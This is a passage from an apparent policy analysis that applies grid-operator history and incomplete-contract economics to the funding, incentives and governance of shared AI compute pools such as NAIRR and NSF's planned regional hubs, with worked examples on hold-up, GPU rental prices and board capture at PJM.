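There is still a theoretical case for a for-profit operator. Boyce and Hollis (2005) argue in *Governance of electricity transmission systems* that industry can capture the directors of a non-profit operator, whereas a for-profit operator does not face the same political pressure. Two failed schemes can't settle this argument, since each had several things wrong with it, but both suggest that profit works badly when the operator's job keeps changing, because the parties must renegotiate the contract each time. Pollitt thought a narrower set of tasks might suit a competitive tender, though he expected inflexibility there too. The funder of a compute pool could probably specify a help desk or a billing system in a contract much more easily than the fair treatment of researchers.

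### Do non-profit operators let costs grow?

An operator with no profit motive may also have little reason to keep its costs down. According to the Cato Institute's *Can Nonprofit Transmission Be Independent*, supporters of non-profit operators in the American debate around 2000 feared that for-profit transmission companies would act as monopolists, while the other side expected non-profits to be inefficient.

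Costs did rise quickly at first. Margot Lutzenhiser, an economist at the Public Power Council, which represents the customers' side, calculated that US grid operators' total operating expenses had grown by 143% since 2000, or about 20% a year. But the operators were also adding territory and markets during this period, so the increase alone is not evidence of waste.

Cost per unit of electricity is a better guide. GAO's *Electricity Restructuring* (2008), a study by the US Congress's audit office, found that six operators spent $4.8 billion from 2002 to 2006, after adjusting for inflation. Cost per megawatt-hour rose at three of them and fell at the other three, including PJM. The fall at PJM may partly reflect accounting, because GAO's PJM figures for the first two years of that period were much higher than what PJM had billed.

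Comparisons with for-profit operators are also difficult. Pollitt's figures put operating and maintenance costs at about $4 per person served at PJM and $6 at New York's operator, against $1.55 for system operation at National Grid. But National Grid did not run several of the markets that the American operators ran. Greenfield and Kwoka (2011), in *The Cost Structure of Regional Transmission Organizations*, tried to separate the effects of functions performed, experience and scale on costs, using the different times at which seven operators had started their various functions. They found support for some of these explanations but not others. The evidence therefore doesn't show that non-profit status caused the growth in costs, and all of it is at least fifteen years old.

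Weak scrutiny is easier to demonstrate. In 2006, ISO New England's expenses were 87 cents per megawatt-hour, while the electricity cost $62.74, so few customers had much to gain from studying its budget. Taking part was also a lot of work, since one operator held more than 600 open meetings in 2007. GAO also found that FERC did not regularly check the spending that operators reported, and an error of millions of dollars stayed on FERC's website for over a year.

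Some customers complained to GAO that operators were too cautious, and believed that operators were paying power stations to remain available when the grid didn't need them. The limited-penalty argument predicts the opposite, and the difference is probably due to who pays for the precautions. The operator pays in the storage example, but if users pay, an operator with even a little to lose will want every precaution available, including wasteful ones. A compute operator might therefore spend too little on its own backups while imposing excessive security checks on providers and researchers, who pay for them.

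### The problem of rewarding what is easy to count

Paying an operator for good performance may not solve these problems, because only some parts of performance are easy to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when someone has several tasks that compete for the same time, a strong reward for one draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose an engineer at a compute pool can spend an hour either tuning the scheduling software, which puts 50 idle GPU-hours to use, or helping a new user, which puts 10 to use. If a GPU-hour is worth $2, the added use is worth $100 from tuning and $20 from helping. But helping also gets a laboratory started with AI, which is worth another $150 that doesn't show up in usage figures. The hour of help is therefore worth $170, compared with $100 for tuning.

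Suppose the funder pays the operator 10 cents for each GPU-hour used. Tuning earns it $5 and helping earns it $1, so the engineer tunes. If the funder responds to complaints about poor support by doubling the rate, tuning's advantage grows from $4 to $8. A flat fee would at least leave the engineer free to help.

Utilisation, the share of available time that a machine is busy, also conflicts with prompt access. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a job, where u is utilisation. That average is four job-lengths at 80% utilisation and nineteen at 95%. Waits are shorter on large clusters but still rise steeply as the clusters fill up. An operator that raises utilisation from 80% to 95% may therefore report success while its users are much worse off.

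Holmström and Milgrom also connected incentives to ownership. Strong rewards for output are less likely to make people abuse a machine they own, because they bear the loss if it wears out. A pool operator that is paid by the GPU-hour and doesn't own the machines lacks that restraint, so it might postpone maintenance and leave the owner with the repair bill. Weak incentives may therefore suit a non-owning operator better than an owner.

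Holmström and Milgrom's analysis is theoretical, but grid operators seem to have the problem it describes. Pollitt noted that an ISO produces so many things that it would be hard to design a complete set of performance measures. A compute pool may be somewhat easier to measure, since its software records every job. But nobody can tell from those records whether a rejected proposal deserved compute time, or whether a student gave up because nobody answered her question.

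### What could motivate a compute operator

The threat of losing the contract is probably a public funder's strongest tool. It adds the value of future work to what the operator can lose. In the storage example, the operator has 10 and needs 25 at stake. If an accident makes the operator 50 percentage points more likely to lose the next contract, that contract has to be worth 30 to it to cover the missing 15. A non-profit earns no profit from renewal, but it keeps its staff, its standing and the money the contract contributes to overheads.

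This threat works only if the funder could realistically hire someone else. NSF can decline to renew the NAIRR centre's award, but replacing the centre would be difficult if only the current team understood the software. The funder therefore needs the right to use the code and records, good documentation, and at least one other organisation that could take over. Regions rarely replace their grid operators, which may be one reason this kind of discipline has been weak there.

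Suppliers can threaten to leave as well. Pollitt reported that companies in the Midwest's grid had threatened to withdraw if they did not get market arrangements they liked. These threats make an operator attentive to its suppliers, but they could easily make it less neutral, because a company that donates a tenth of a pool's computing time can threaten to leave much more effectively than a college with one research project.

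Reputation and professional pride are motives that cost the funder less. California's ISO survived the state's electricity crisis of 2000–01, though the separate power exchange collapsed. Drawing on a history of the ISO, Pollitt described many of its employees as devoted to it despite heavy outside criticism. This is a single, flattering case, but it illustrates that people don't work only to avoid fines. The two supercomputer centres that run NAIRR's operations also have a reputation to protect with NSF, which supports their other machines. However, reputation depends on what users can see, and users who notice a three-day outage may never notice that one laboratory's jobs tend to start sooner than another's.

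Published measures could make more of this visible. GAO recommended that FERC develop standard measures of grid operators' performance, and the experts it consulted thought tracking some of these might encourage improvement. A compute operator could publish waiting times by size of institution, the share of first-time applicants who get computing time, and how long users wait for help. Providers would have to share their queue records. Outsiders could also examine a random sample of allocation decisions. As with the home graphics cards described earlier, checks have to be more frequent when a cheat would lose less if caught.

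Publishing the figures without attaching a payment to each one should reduce the measurement problem, but it won't eliminate it. If NSF bases renewal mainly on the number of users, the operator will concentrate on that number. Reviewers would do better to look at many measures, interview people who left the pool, and use their judgement.

Managers' bonuses can be much smaller than the damage they are meant to prevent, because managers don't personally pay for the precautions. If arranging the storage precaution takes effort that a manager values at $1,000 and reduces the chance of losing a bonus by eight percentage points, a bonus of $12,500 is enough. In FERC's 2008 proceeding, a group of Californian cities proposed tying some of senior managers' discretionary pay to compliance with reliability rules. But managers who lose money for each recorded violation have a reason not to record violations.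 PJM received credit for reporting its own violations, and a compute operator's bonus scheme would need to give similar credit. Bonuses also seem better suited to security and uptime than to fairness, which is harder to measure.

Insurance could replace the operator's missing assets if the insurer can see how careful the operator is. In the storage example, full cover would cost 10 a year without the precaution and 2 with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs, so the operator would save 8 on premiums by spending 2 on the precaution. But if the insurer can't tell whether the operator takes the precaution, the premium is the same either way, and the operator has even less reason to be careful than it did without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reached the same conclusion about compulsory insurance in general. He added that requiring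 a minimum level of assets can keep some parties with few assets out of an activity, and for a compute pool these could include capable small non-profits.

An operator is unlikely to buy full insurance by choice. If it had assets of 10 and could cause a loss of 100, nine-tenths of its premium would cover damage it would never have to pay for itself. *The judgment proof problem* gives this as a reason why even people who dislike risk may decline insurance. The funder would therefore have to require the insurance, and let the operator keep some of the savings from a lower premium. An insurer could inspect backups, security updates and access controls fairly easily. It could do much less about favouritism, since a researcher whose compute job started two days late would rarely know why and would have little to claim for.

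## Who pays for new capacity when the operator cannot

An operator that owns almost nothing can't pay for a new cluster, so someone else has to. That investor will hesitate if it fears the operator will demand a better deal for itself once the money is spent, a risk known as hold-up.

### What contracts leave out

In the summer of 1983, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart tried to work out why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Formal models at the time assumed that contracts covered every possible event, but real contracts have gaps. Hart (2017) recalled in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that the two came to see the key question as who decides what the contract leaves out. They concluded that owning an asset means holding the rights to make those decisions about it, called residual control rights.

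*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of books from a printer. The publisher then learns that a second print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't mention one, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. The second run will probably go ahead, since both sides can gain from it, but a printer who owns the press can charge more for it because they can refuse.

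A contract between a university and a compute pool might likewise guarantee the pool 80% of a cluster's hours for a set fee without covering new security software that slows every job. The university has final control over its machines, while the operator has final control over its portal and therefore over how many users the portal sends to the university.

Such gaps expose one side to hold-up once it has committed itself. Hart describes a power plant next to a coal mine. Their contract sets the quantity, price and quality of the coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, the ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheap to dig but expensive to burn, and the contract lets the mine supply it. The mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal, because hauling coal from another mine could be very expensive. The plant's owner may well foresee this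 and build the plant equally far from several mines, accepting higher transport costs to avoid depending on one supplier.

In this theory, the harm happens before any dispute, when one party doesn't dare to make an investment. Once the gap in the contract becomes obvious, the parties can still bargain their way to a sensible outcome.

### A worthwhile cluster that nobody builds

Suppose a university can build a cluster for 100, and the cluster would be worth 130 to the pool's users over its life. The university and the operator can't settle every term in advance, so they bargain after the university has spent the 100 and the machines are running. If the talks fail, the university can put the cluster to another use worth 60.

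Staying in the pool therefore creates a gain of 70 for the two sides to share. If they split it equally, the university gets 60 + 35 = 95. The university foresees this and doesn't build, although the cluster would have been worth 30 more than it cost.

Now suppose the best outside use is worth 90. The gain from staying is only 40, and the university gets 90 + 20 = 110, so it builds. In general, with an equal split, it builds if

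(V + R) / 2 ≥ C, or R ≥ 2C − V

where V is the cluster's value in the pool, R its value in the best outside use and C its cost. Here the outside use must be worth at least 70.

The threshold depends on the assumption that the gain is split equally. If the university could keep two-thirds of the gain, an outside use worth 40 would be enough. A non-profit operator that presses for lower fees so that it can give more time to students deters the university just as much as a profit-seeking one.

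Hart points out that the problem disappears if the parties can write the investment itself into the contract. The pool's funder could pay the university 5 in advance to build a cluster to an agreed design, which would bring the university's total to 100. A contract can easily specify the number of chips and the opening date, but it is much harder to specify that the university will hire a good engineer and let her spend months tuning the system for outside users.

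### When the owners can walk away

The operator has investments to protect too. Suppose it could spend 15 on adapting its scheduling software to this cluster's unusual chips, which would raise the cluster's value in the pool from 130 to 154. The adaptation is useless elsewhere, so once it works, the university can threaten to leave and claim half of the extra 24. That would leave the operator with 12, less than the 15 it would have spent, so it doesn't adapt the software. An operator that owned the cluster would go ahead, because it would keep the whole 24.

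The problem gets worse as more owners become indispensable. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates this with a chef on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon who charters the yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the tycoon's agreement to profit from his training. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, since other skippers are available. He then expects half, or 120, so he trains.

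A pool operator can be in the chef's position. Suppose it could spend 10 to link one university's chips to another's medical images, and the link would add 24 in value, split evenly between the operator and the owners. If one university owned both the chips and the images, the operator would keep 12 and build the link. With two owners, it would keep only 8, less than it spent, so it wouldn't build. A portal that serves twenty similar clusters is a much safer investment, because any one of them can leave without taking much of the portal's value. A non-owning operator will therefore tend to prefer general tools to deep integration with one provider, though nobody seems to have tested this on compute pools.

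Public funding reduces the problem. NSF pays the NAIRR Operations Center for its software whether or not a particular provider stays, so the centre doesn't lose its own money when one leaves. But its staff's time can still be wasted, so an engineer has little reason to master the quirks of a cloud service that the catalogue may soon list as "on pause".

The best-known evidence for the theory is George Baker and Thomas Hubbard's work on American trucking, which Hart cites. A driver who owns his truck has a reason to look after it. If a computer in the cab lets the trucking firm check how he drives, then under the theory it is better for the firm to own the truck, as an article on the economics site VoxEU explains. Monitoring could similarly change who should own a cluster. If software records each chip's temperature and workload, a contract can cover wear and tear that would otherwise be a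 reason for whoever runs the machine to own it.

### How easily AI chips find another use

Hold-up is a serious threat only if the equipment is worth much less elsewhere, as with a power line, which has almost no other use. A standard AI chip can run jobs for thousands of customers, many of whom were short of chips in 2026.

*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, cites Silicon Data figures for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Its rent rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. Rent for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, using data from another firm, Ornn, reports that rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 from January to October. The B200 increase is far larger than the one Silicon Data found. Every model in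 Ornn's data cost between 9% and 143% more to rent than it would have if chips lost value evenly over six years. The analysis comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, but both sets of figures show rents rising.

Owners still need to be careful about which price they use. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that one cloud company, Nebius, raised its on-demand price to $4.50. The gap between advertised and transaction prices could decide whether a cluster gets built. If the university in the example used advertised prices to value its outside option at 90, the transaction price would put it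 at about 70, right at the threshold.

Chips also age quickly, though accountants disagree about the rate. Some companies assume a useful life of about three years, and others longer. If a cluster costs 100 and loses value evenly, after two years it is worth 67 on a six-year life but only 33 on a three-year life. An owner whose first contract with a pool ends at that point will have a much stronger bargaining position if the useful life is six years.

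Advertised prices give mixed evidence on whether chips rent for less as they age. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares these prices in October 2024 and November 2026 by chip generation. The median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The mix of chips and providers changed over the period, so some of the rise in the newest group may come from more expensive models entering the market.

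A chip's value probably depends more on the type of work it does than on its age alone. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* notes that many large models run best on Nvidia's newest linked systems, while H100s can still offer the best value for training. In April 2026 the investor Tunguz saw a widening gap between B200 and H200 rents as a sign that older chips were losing value because new AI models demanded newer designs, but by October H200 rents had risen by a larger percentage since January than B200 rents.

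The rest of a cluster is harder to redeploy than its chips. Suppose the university spends 100, with 80 going to chips and 20 to a standard building and network. If the chips keep 90% of their value in outside use and the rest keeps 10%, the cluster is worth 74 in outside use and the university builds it. If the university instead spends 60 on chips and 40 on a secure area for hospital records and a fast link to a local laboratory, the cluster is worth 58 in outside use and the university doesn't build it. The theory therefore predicts that underinvestment will be greatest in specialised systems, which are also the hardest for researchers to rent commercially.

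High rents protect owners from hold-up but make them more likely to leave. If the value of the cluster's outside use rose to 140, the cluster would be worth more outside the pool than in it. According to Ornn's figures, a company donating H200 time gave up 2.6 times as much rent per hour in October as in January. Rents could also fall again, so an investor in 2026 has to guess what a used chip will earn in 2029, and rents during a shortage are a poor guide.

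### How grids divide planning from building

Grid operators plan new lines that other companies build. Pollitt thought an independent system operator (ISO) was extremely well placed to plan them, since it sees where the bottlenecks are and how future demand will worsen them. The ISO evaluates possible projects, and line owners raise the money.

This works badly when the company with the money to expand a line would lose profit by doing so. In the earlier example, a town got 60 of its 100 megawatts over a full line at $20 a megawatt-hour, and the other 40 from a local station at $50. Expanding the line to carry all 100 would cut payments to power stations by $1,200 an hour. But if the line's owner also owned the local station, which costs $40 a megawatt-hour to run, it would lose $400 of profit an hour by expanding the line.

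Chile had a similar problem until Endesa, its largest power generator, sold its transmission business. Pollitt found that Endesa's ownership of transmission lines had delayed expansions that would have helped its rivals. Argentina separated generation and transmission from the start of its reforms, and let companies bid to build new lines, with users involved in the decision.

PJM's record is less clear. In 2006 the extra cost of working around its congested lines was 7.7% of its total billing, well above the total cost of transmission service. PJM then announced a large building programme, which Pollitt called belated. Some congestion is efficient, because a line that is full for only a few hours a year may not be worth expanding. Where investment was too low in the United States, Pollitt blamed regulators, who had refused to let owners recover the cost of new lines through regulated charges.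 He concluded that ISOs seem to solve the problem of fair access but not the problem of inadequate investment, and "may even create it".

Pollitt discussed a counterargument, a theoretical model by Helmuth Cremer and colleagues in which a company that owns both lines and power stations invests better because its power stations share the benefits of a new line. He thought the model's assumptions were extreme and that it couldn't explain the alleged underinvestment at PJM. He accepted that a separate line company might build too much if its regulator was weak, but saw no evidence of this in Europe.

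AI companies could have reasons to finance shared computing or to avoid it. A cloud company that sells computing to universities might not want to finance a pool that offers it free, while a chip maker could gain from training thousands of students on its hardware. There is no good evidence on which motive is stronger. But a reluctant owner matters less in computing than on a power grid, because a funder can ask someone else to build a cluster hundreds of miles away.

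Planning by a body that doesn't pay for new capacity has its own problems. CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs* criticises US grid planners for often assuming that a data centre will draw its full demand from the grid at the worst possible moment, even if it has batteries and generators. This assumption can lead to expensive new lines and long waits. CSIS favours letting such data centres connect sooner if they agree to cut their use in emergencies.

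Planners also have to work out which requests are real. Texas had proposals for about 156 gigawatts of new data centres by 2030, according to White & Case's *Grid operators propose innovative measures to manage electricity demand from data centers*. But its grid operator approved studies for only about 3 gigawatts in the year to June 2025. The state now charges large projects at least $100,000 for a study and requires proof that they control a site. A compute pool that gives time away should expect inflated requests too, and it can't easily charge a graduate student a deposit. Measured use is probably a better guide than requests to how many chips the pool needs.

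### Four ways to get others to build

The usual remedies all give the owner some protection before it spends money. They differ in who loses money if the machines sit idle or age faster than expected.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost of idle machines | Who loses if chips age quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term purchase contract | The buyer, up to the minimum it guaranteed | The buyer during the contract, then the owner |
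| Payment for future availability | Buyers pay for readiness; the owner loses the income from use | Mostly the owner |
| Regulated return | All customers, through their charges | All customers, unless the regulator refuses |
| Public capital grant | The owner pays the running costs; the public has already spent its share | The public and the owner, according to what each paid |

#### Long-term purchase contracts

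Electricity companies increasingly ask data centres for long commitments before building new capacity. American Electric Power in Ohio makes data centres above 25 megawatts pay for 85% of their expected monthly load. Dominion Energy has proposed a 14-year purchase commitment for large users.

If a pool reserved 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour on the Ohio terms and used 600 of them, it would pay for 850. Each GPU-hour it used would cost $2.83, between the $2 and $3.33 of the two contracts compared earlier. The owner would still lose the income from 150 idle chips, so it would have some reason to help the pool find users.

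These contracts also help owners borrow. In July 2026 Nebius raised about $775 million in debt backed by its installed GPUs and its customers' contracted payments, according to Asianet Newsable. A pool's promise to buy computing time could back a loan in the same way if lenders believe the pool will still have funding in year four, which is harder to believe when public budgets are set annually.

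A 14-year contract makes little sense for chips that may be obsolete in five years. A shorter contract, or one that lets the owner replace the chips with newer models that perform at least as well, would suit a compute pool better. India's purchases of GPU time from private suppliers could provide evidence on how such terms work.

#### Payments for future availability

Some power stations run only on the hottest and coldest days. Suppose one costs 60 a year to keep ready and earns 45 from the electricity it sells. Without another 15 it will close, and the grid will be short of power when demand is highest. A capacity payment covers the gap. The owner promises to have the station available in a future year and is paid for this on top of its electricity sales.

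PJM holds auctions for these promises. White & Case reported in 2025 that the auction for the year beginning in June 2028 was due in May 2026. When Pollitt compared seven American operators, those in California and the southern plains didn't run such a market. PJM spent about $3.5 million a year administering its own, a small sum compared with the payments to power stations.

Electricity buyers pay for new capacity, though the new demand may come from only a few of them. PJM's market monitor, an independent watchdog, attributed the tight conditions in 2025 "almost entirely" to data centres. In response, PJM proposed letting new customers of 50 megawatts or more avoid capacity charges if they agreed to cut their use first in a shortage.

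A compute pool that expects urgent work, such as modelling during an epidemic, could pay an owner to keep GPUs available. At 50 cents per GPU-hour, keeping 200 GPUs on call for a year would cost $876,000 before anyone used them. The owner could run interruptible jobs on them in the meantime, as OSPool campuses do with their spare machines. The pool should specify performance instead of a chip model, because capacity promised for 2028 may come from chips that nobody sells yet.

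#### Regulated returns

A regulator can let the owner of a power line recover its costs, plus a fair profit, from everyone who uses the grid. This protects the owner well against hold-up as long as the regulator keeps its word. It also moves the risk of building an unnecessary line from the owner to its customers.

The method relies on customers who can't leave, and most customers of a compute pool can. Suppose a cluster costs 100 and loses value evenly over five years, and the regulator allows an 8% return. The owner must collect 28 in the first year. If 100 laboratories share this equally, each pays 0.28. If 30 leave for cheaper chips elsewhere, the remaining 70 must each pay 0.40, and more of them will want to leave. The customers of a line have no alternative, and if the line lasts 40 years, its owner must collect only 10.5 in the first year on the same terms.

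#### Public capital grants

A grant reduces how much the owner has at risk. In the original example, the university expected to get back 95 from a cluster costing 100, so a grant of 5 was enough to make the cluster viable. In practice, a funder won't know the exact gap, and universities have an incentive to overstate it. NSF has often paid for most of a research computer, which removes nearly all of the owner's risk but makes the size of the pool depend on the public budget.

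Capital grants can also leave an operator without money for the electricity and staff needed to run the machines. NSF's extension for Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh shows that a funder may have to pay again several years after the purchase. A funder that wants seven years of service should plan from the start to cover running costs for the whole period.

### NSF's hubs: public coordination, private machines

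In July 2026 NSF reversed the usual division of costs with *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), a programme of about $100 million. Public money pays for coordination and people, while partners must supply the machines. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years, with no more than one per state or region.

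NSF will pay for the consortium's coordination, for system administrators and other specialists, and for training teachers, but not for computers, storage, networks, software or cloud services. Universities must find the money for these from states, companies, donors or their own budgets. In their proposals, they have to document that this funding will last all five years, for example with letters of commitment, and explain how members will request and receive computing time.

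An average hub would get about $2 million a year in federal money, while renting 1,000 H100s continuously at October's transaction price would cost about $24 million a year.

Coordination money could still get a cluster built. In the example, the university refused to build when the cluster was worth 130 in the pool and 60 outside it. Suppose NSF pays for specialists who help researchers use the cluster, and this raises its value in the pool to 150. The university's share rises from 95 to 105, which exceeds the cost of 100, so it builds. Any increase of at least 10 in the pool value would be enough. Coordination money is therefore most useful where a cluster is already almost worth building. It will do little for a poor state whose universities can't raise the 100 to build one.

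The university also has to trust NSF to keep providing the specialists. Under the call for proposals, awards may include "termination for convenience" provisions, which let the government end an agreement even if the other side has done nothing wrong. If NSF withdrew the specialists after the university had built its cluster, the cluster's value in the pool could fall back to 130 and the university would be left with 95. A cautious partner would want a long notice period or another source of funding for the specialists.

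Partners may also fail to provide the support they promised. A letter of commitment may not be an enforceable contract, and a donor or state legislature could withdraw its support in the third year. NSF also prohibits voluntary cost sharing in the proposals' budgets, so the partners' spending is outside the formal award, and NSF may have little power to compel it. NSF names Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell among the organisations that intend to support participants. All four sell hardware that the hubs are likely to need, so they have a commercial reason to help at the start, which may weaken after the sale.

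NSF set the first proposal deadline for 4 November 2026, so there are no results yet. The design has an advantage over a pool of unrelated owners because many of the universities that buy machines will also use them, and a cluster that is useful to its owner's scientists keeps much of its value if the consortium breaks up. Small colleges without machines are more at risk from a breakup, although the programme specifically wants hubs to serve them.

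Members can also exploit their dependence on each other. Suppose one university buys a hub's chips and another buys the storage, and neither purchase is much use without the other. Each university must then share the gain from any improvement it makes. Hart and Moore's analysis suggests that one of them should own both. That university would have more reason to improve the system, and the other would have no less, since it already needed its partner's agreement to use the system. If neither will give up its purchase, they could agree on a notice period and a buyout price before ordering anything.

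## Who controls the operator and what keeps it neutral

Universities and companies that put machines into a pool want some say over its operator. So do the researchers who use the machines and the agency that pays the operator. Economists call it capture when any of them gains so much influence that the operator is no longer neutral, even though it still owns none of the machines.

### How an operator loses its neutrality

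Suppose a non-profit company runs a shared pool of machines owned by ten universities, under a five-year government grant. One university supplies 40% of the chips and hints that it will leave unless its researchers get shorter waits. An official at the funding agency mentions that more cancer projects would look good when the grant comes up for renewal. The company's best engineer came from a cloud firm that sells computing time to the pool, and hopes to return there. The company has its offices at a second university, which is bidding for a new cluster and wants its current one to appear in demand.

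The company is now under pressure from a supplier, its funder, one of its own experts and its host, though nobody has broken a rule. Owning little makes some of this pressure worse, because a company without machines or savings can't keep operating on its own if its main supplier or its funder withdraws.

Ties between experts and the industry are probably the hardest to avoid. Pollitt noted that people with the skill to run a grid, whether on the board or in daily operations, often have close links to the companies that trade on it. Around 2010 the Midwest's grid operator, MISO, barred from its board anyone who had worked for a member company in the previous two years. Directors could keep a fixed pension from a member if it didn't involve owning the company's shares. A stricter rule would probably have excluded many of the people who understood the job.

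### Three kinds of board

An operator's board is supposed to resist these pressures. FERC's Order 2000 put independence first among the characteristics required of a regional grid operator. The federal rule forbids financial ties to market participants and control by them.

Some operators have a fully independent board. In Pollitt's survey of boards around 2010, directors at PJM and at the New York and New England operators could not have a financial stake in companies in their markets. But whoever chooses these directors can usually replace them. The directors may also know less than the companies whose requests they judge.

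Other boards give seats to the members. Around 2010 the Texas operator's board had six directors from the industry, three consumer representatives, five independents, the chief executive and a state regulator who couldn't vote. Decisions needed a two-thirds majority, or ten votes with all 15 voting directors present, so the six industry directors could block any decision by voting together. Industry directors understand the system and are affected by their decisions, but they can stop changes that would cost their employers money.

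A third design, which MISO uses today, puts independent directors in charge and gives the members a separate advisory body. Pollitt cites a 1996 paper in which Barker and colleagues favoured this arrangement but warned that the regulator would have to watch the board's independence closely. The board can draw on the members' knowledge without needing their permission. However, the members lose their veto over an operator that may overspend. Pollitt thought operators might want extra reliability and new markets partly because others bear the cost.

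Governments sometimes choose the directors instead, which shifts power from companies to politicians. In California, a committee of 36 people from interested groups reviewed the candidates, then the governor nominated all five directors and the state senate confirmed them.

### PJM's members and their directors

PJM's directors cannot have a stake in its members, but the members elect them. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Membership Elects Janet Dietrich to Board of Managers* (2026), an eight-person committee picks the candidates. Five people on the committee represent the five sectors of PJM's membership, and the other three are directors, one of whom chairs it without a vote. The sectors therefore have five of the seven votes. RTO Insider reported that the members voted out two sitting directors in 2025 and later refused to reconsider one of those votes.

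The members also vote on many of PJM's rules. They are divided into five sectors with equal shares of the vote, which are transmission owners, generation owners, local distributors, other suppliers and large customers. A proposal needs two-thirds to pass, so two sectors can block it by voting solidly against it, which limits its support to 60%. Utility Dive reported that a group that researches grid governance told FERC that pairs of sectors had repeatedly blocked measures this way.

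These arrangements attracted little public attention until prices in PJM's capacity auctions rose sharply in 2024 as data centres' demand grew. Some utilities raised their rates by 20% or more. State governors then demanded two of the nine seats on PJM's board. E&E News' *Governors push PJM to hold down power costs* reports that PJM cited its rules on filling vacancies when it turned down their candidates, two former FERC commissioners from opposite parties. Utility Dive noted that states have a formal role in governing MISO and the operator of the southern plains, but not PJM.

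In July 2026 FERC held a conference on the dispute. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis" and threatened to impose reforms if the parties couldn't agree by the end of September. Commissioner David LaCerte argued that directors were so afraid of dismissal that they weren't using the powers they already had. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, asked whether the staff's job was to please the members or to serve the public.

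PJM's managers responded with eight proposals. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026) says that members' votes would become advisory, directors would serve nine years instead of three, and states would appoint some of the nominating committee. Longer terms could make a large difference. If elections are spread evenly, members now choose three of the nine directors each year and can replace a majority in two years. With nine-year terms, they would need five years. The change to the committee looks weaker, because ending the sectors' majority would take three state appointees, and members would still elect the directors.

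On 30 September the members rejected this plan and one from consumer advocates, and passed one written by a group of members. *A "Grave Legitimacy Crisis" at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) quotes PJM telling FERC that the states' representatives did not find it satisfactory. *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator* (Power Play NJ, 2026), a campaigner's account, objects that companies could still block proposals that states want to take to federal regulators. *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians' Hands on the Grid* (Willis) is written from the opposite side, for the gas industry. It reports that the members adopted the detailed rules on 18 November, and agrees that PJM's managers had offered the states more than the members would accept.

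The members used their veto to reject a plan that would have removed that veto, which suggests that serious reform has to come from outside. Peskoe (2026), in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance*, argues that FERC has the authority to impose such reform. FERC could change who may file proposals with it and alter the nominating committee.

PJM's experience is good evidence that banning financial ties is not enough to keep an operator neutral, because a director with no shares to protect may still want to keep their seat. The dispute doesn't show that PJM favours particular companies when it runs the grid. It started over high prices, and demand had grown much faster than supply. The governors aren't neutral either, since they want lower bills. A board that held prices down to please them could scare off the investors who build power stations.

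### Threats to leave

Several participants at FERC's conference wanted PJM to copy MISO's advisory system. But Pollitt reports, as mentioned earlier, that MISO's members have threatened to leave, and he calls such threats "a clear problem with voluntary ISOs". His one-sentence account, taken from a 2009 article by Puga and Lesser, doesn't show how often this happened or what the members won.

A company's threat to leave can have an effect even if the company stays. American Electric Power, a large utility, said in 2026 that it was considering leaving PJM. By July, Swett was citing line owners' talk of leaving as part of the crisis. The utility also supports making members' votes advisory. A company big enough to leave may not need a binding vote, but a small one would lose its only influence.

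States can make the same threat. The governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia said they would leave PJM unless states got a bigger role, but Canary Media's *Why states are threatening to leave PJM* judged that they probably wouldn't leave. Mark Christie, one of the rejected candidates for the board, pointed out that states regulate the utilities and can tell them to leave.

An operator can weaken these threats by making it expensive to leave. When PJM planned to buy new capacity in 2026 for terms of up to 15 years, it proposed that a line owner that left would remain responsible for the commitments tied to its departure. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*, FERC's preliminary view was that this might be unreasonable, because the line owner would pay for capacity that benefits the companies supplying electricity to customers.

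A company that donates computing time to a shared pool would probably donate less, or nothing, if it had to pay to stop. A milder rule would let a provider leave at any time as long as it kept supporting the projects it had already accepted until they were finished. Researchers wouldn't lose work halfway through, and the provider couldn't gain leverage by threatening to cut off their projects.

### The double role of the San Diego and Texas centres

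NSF put a director and a leadership team in charge of the NAIRR Operations Center. They answer to an NSF office, and an advisory board is an option for later. Because the center has no board like PJM's, it matters more which organization hosts it.

The host, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), and its partner, the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), are also resource providers, with about 55% of the newer Nvidia chips in the pilot's catalogue. All five of the Operations Center's leaders work at SDSC or TACC, and one of them, Frank Würthwein, directs both SDSC and the Operations Center. TACC also leads a large NSF computing facility, and its executive director, Dan Stanzione, told Bruch that this facility would provide computing that NAIRR's users will need.

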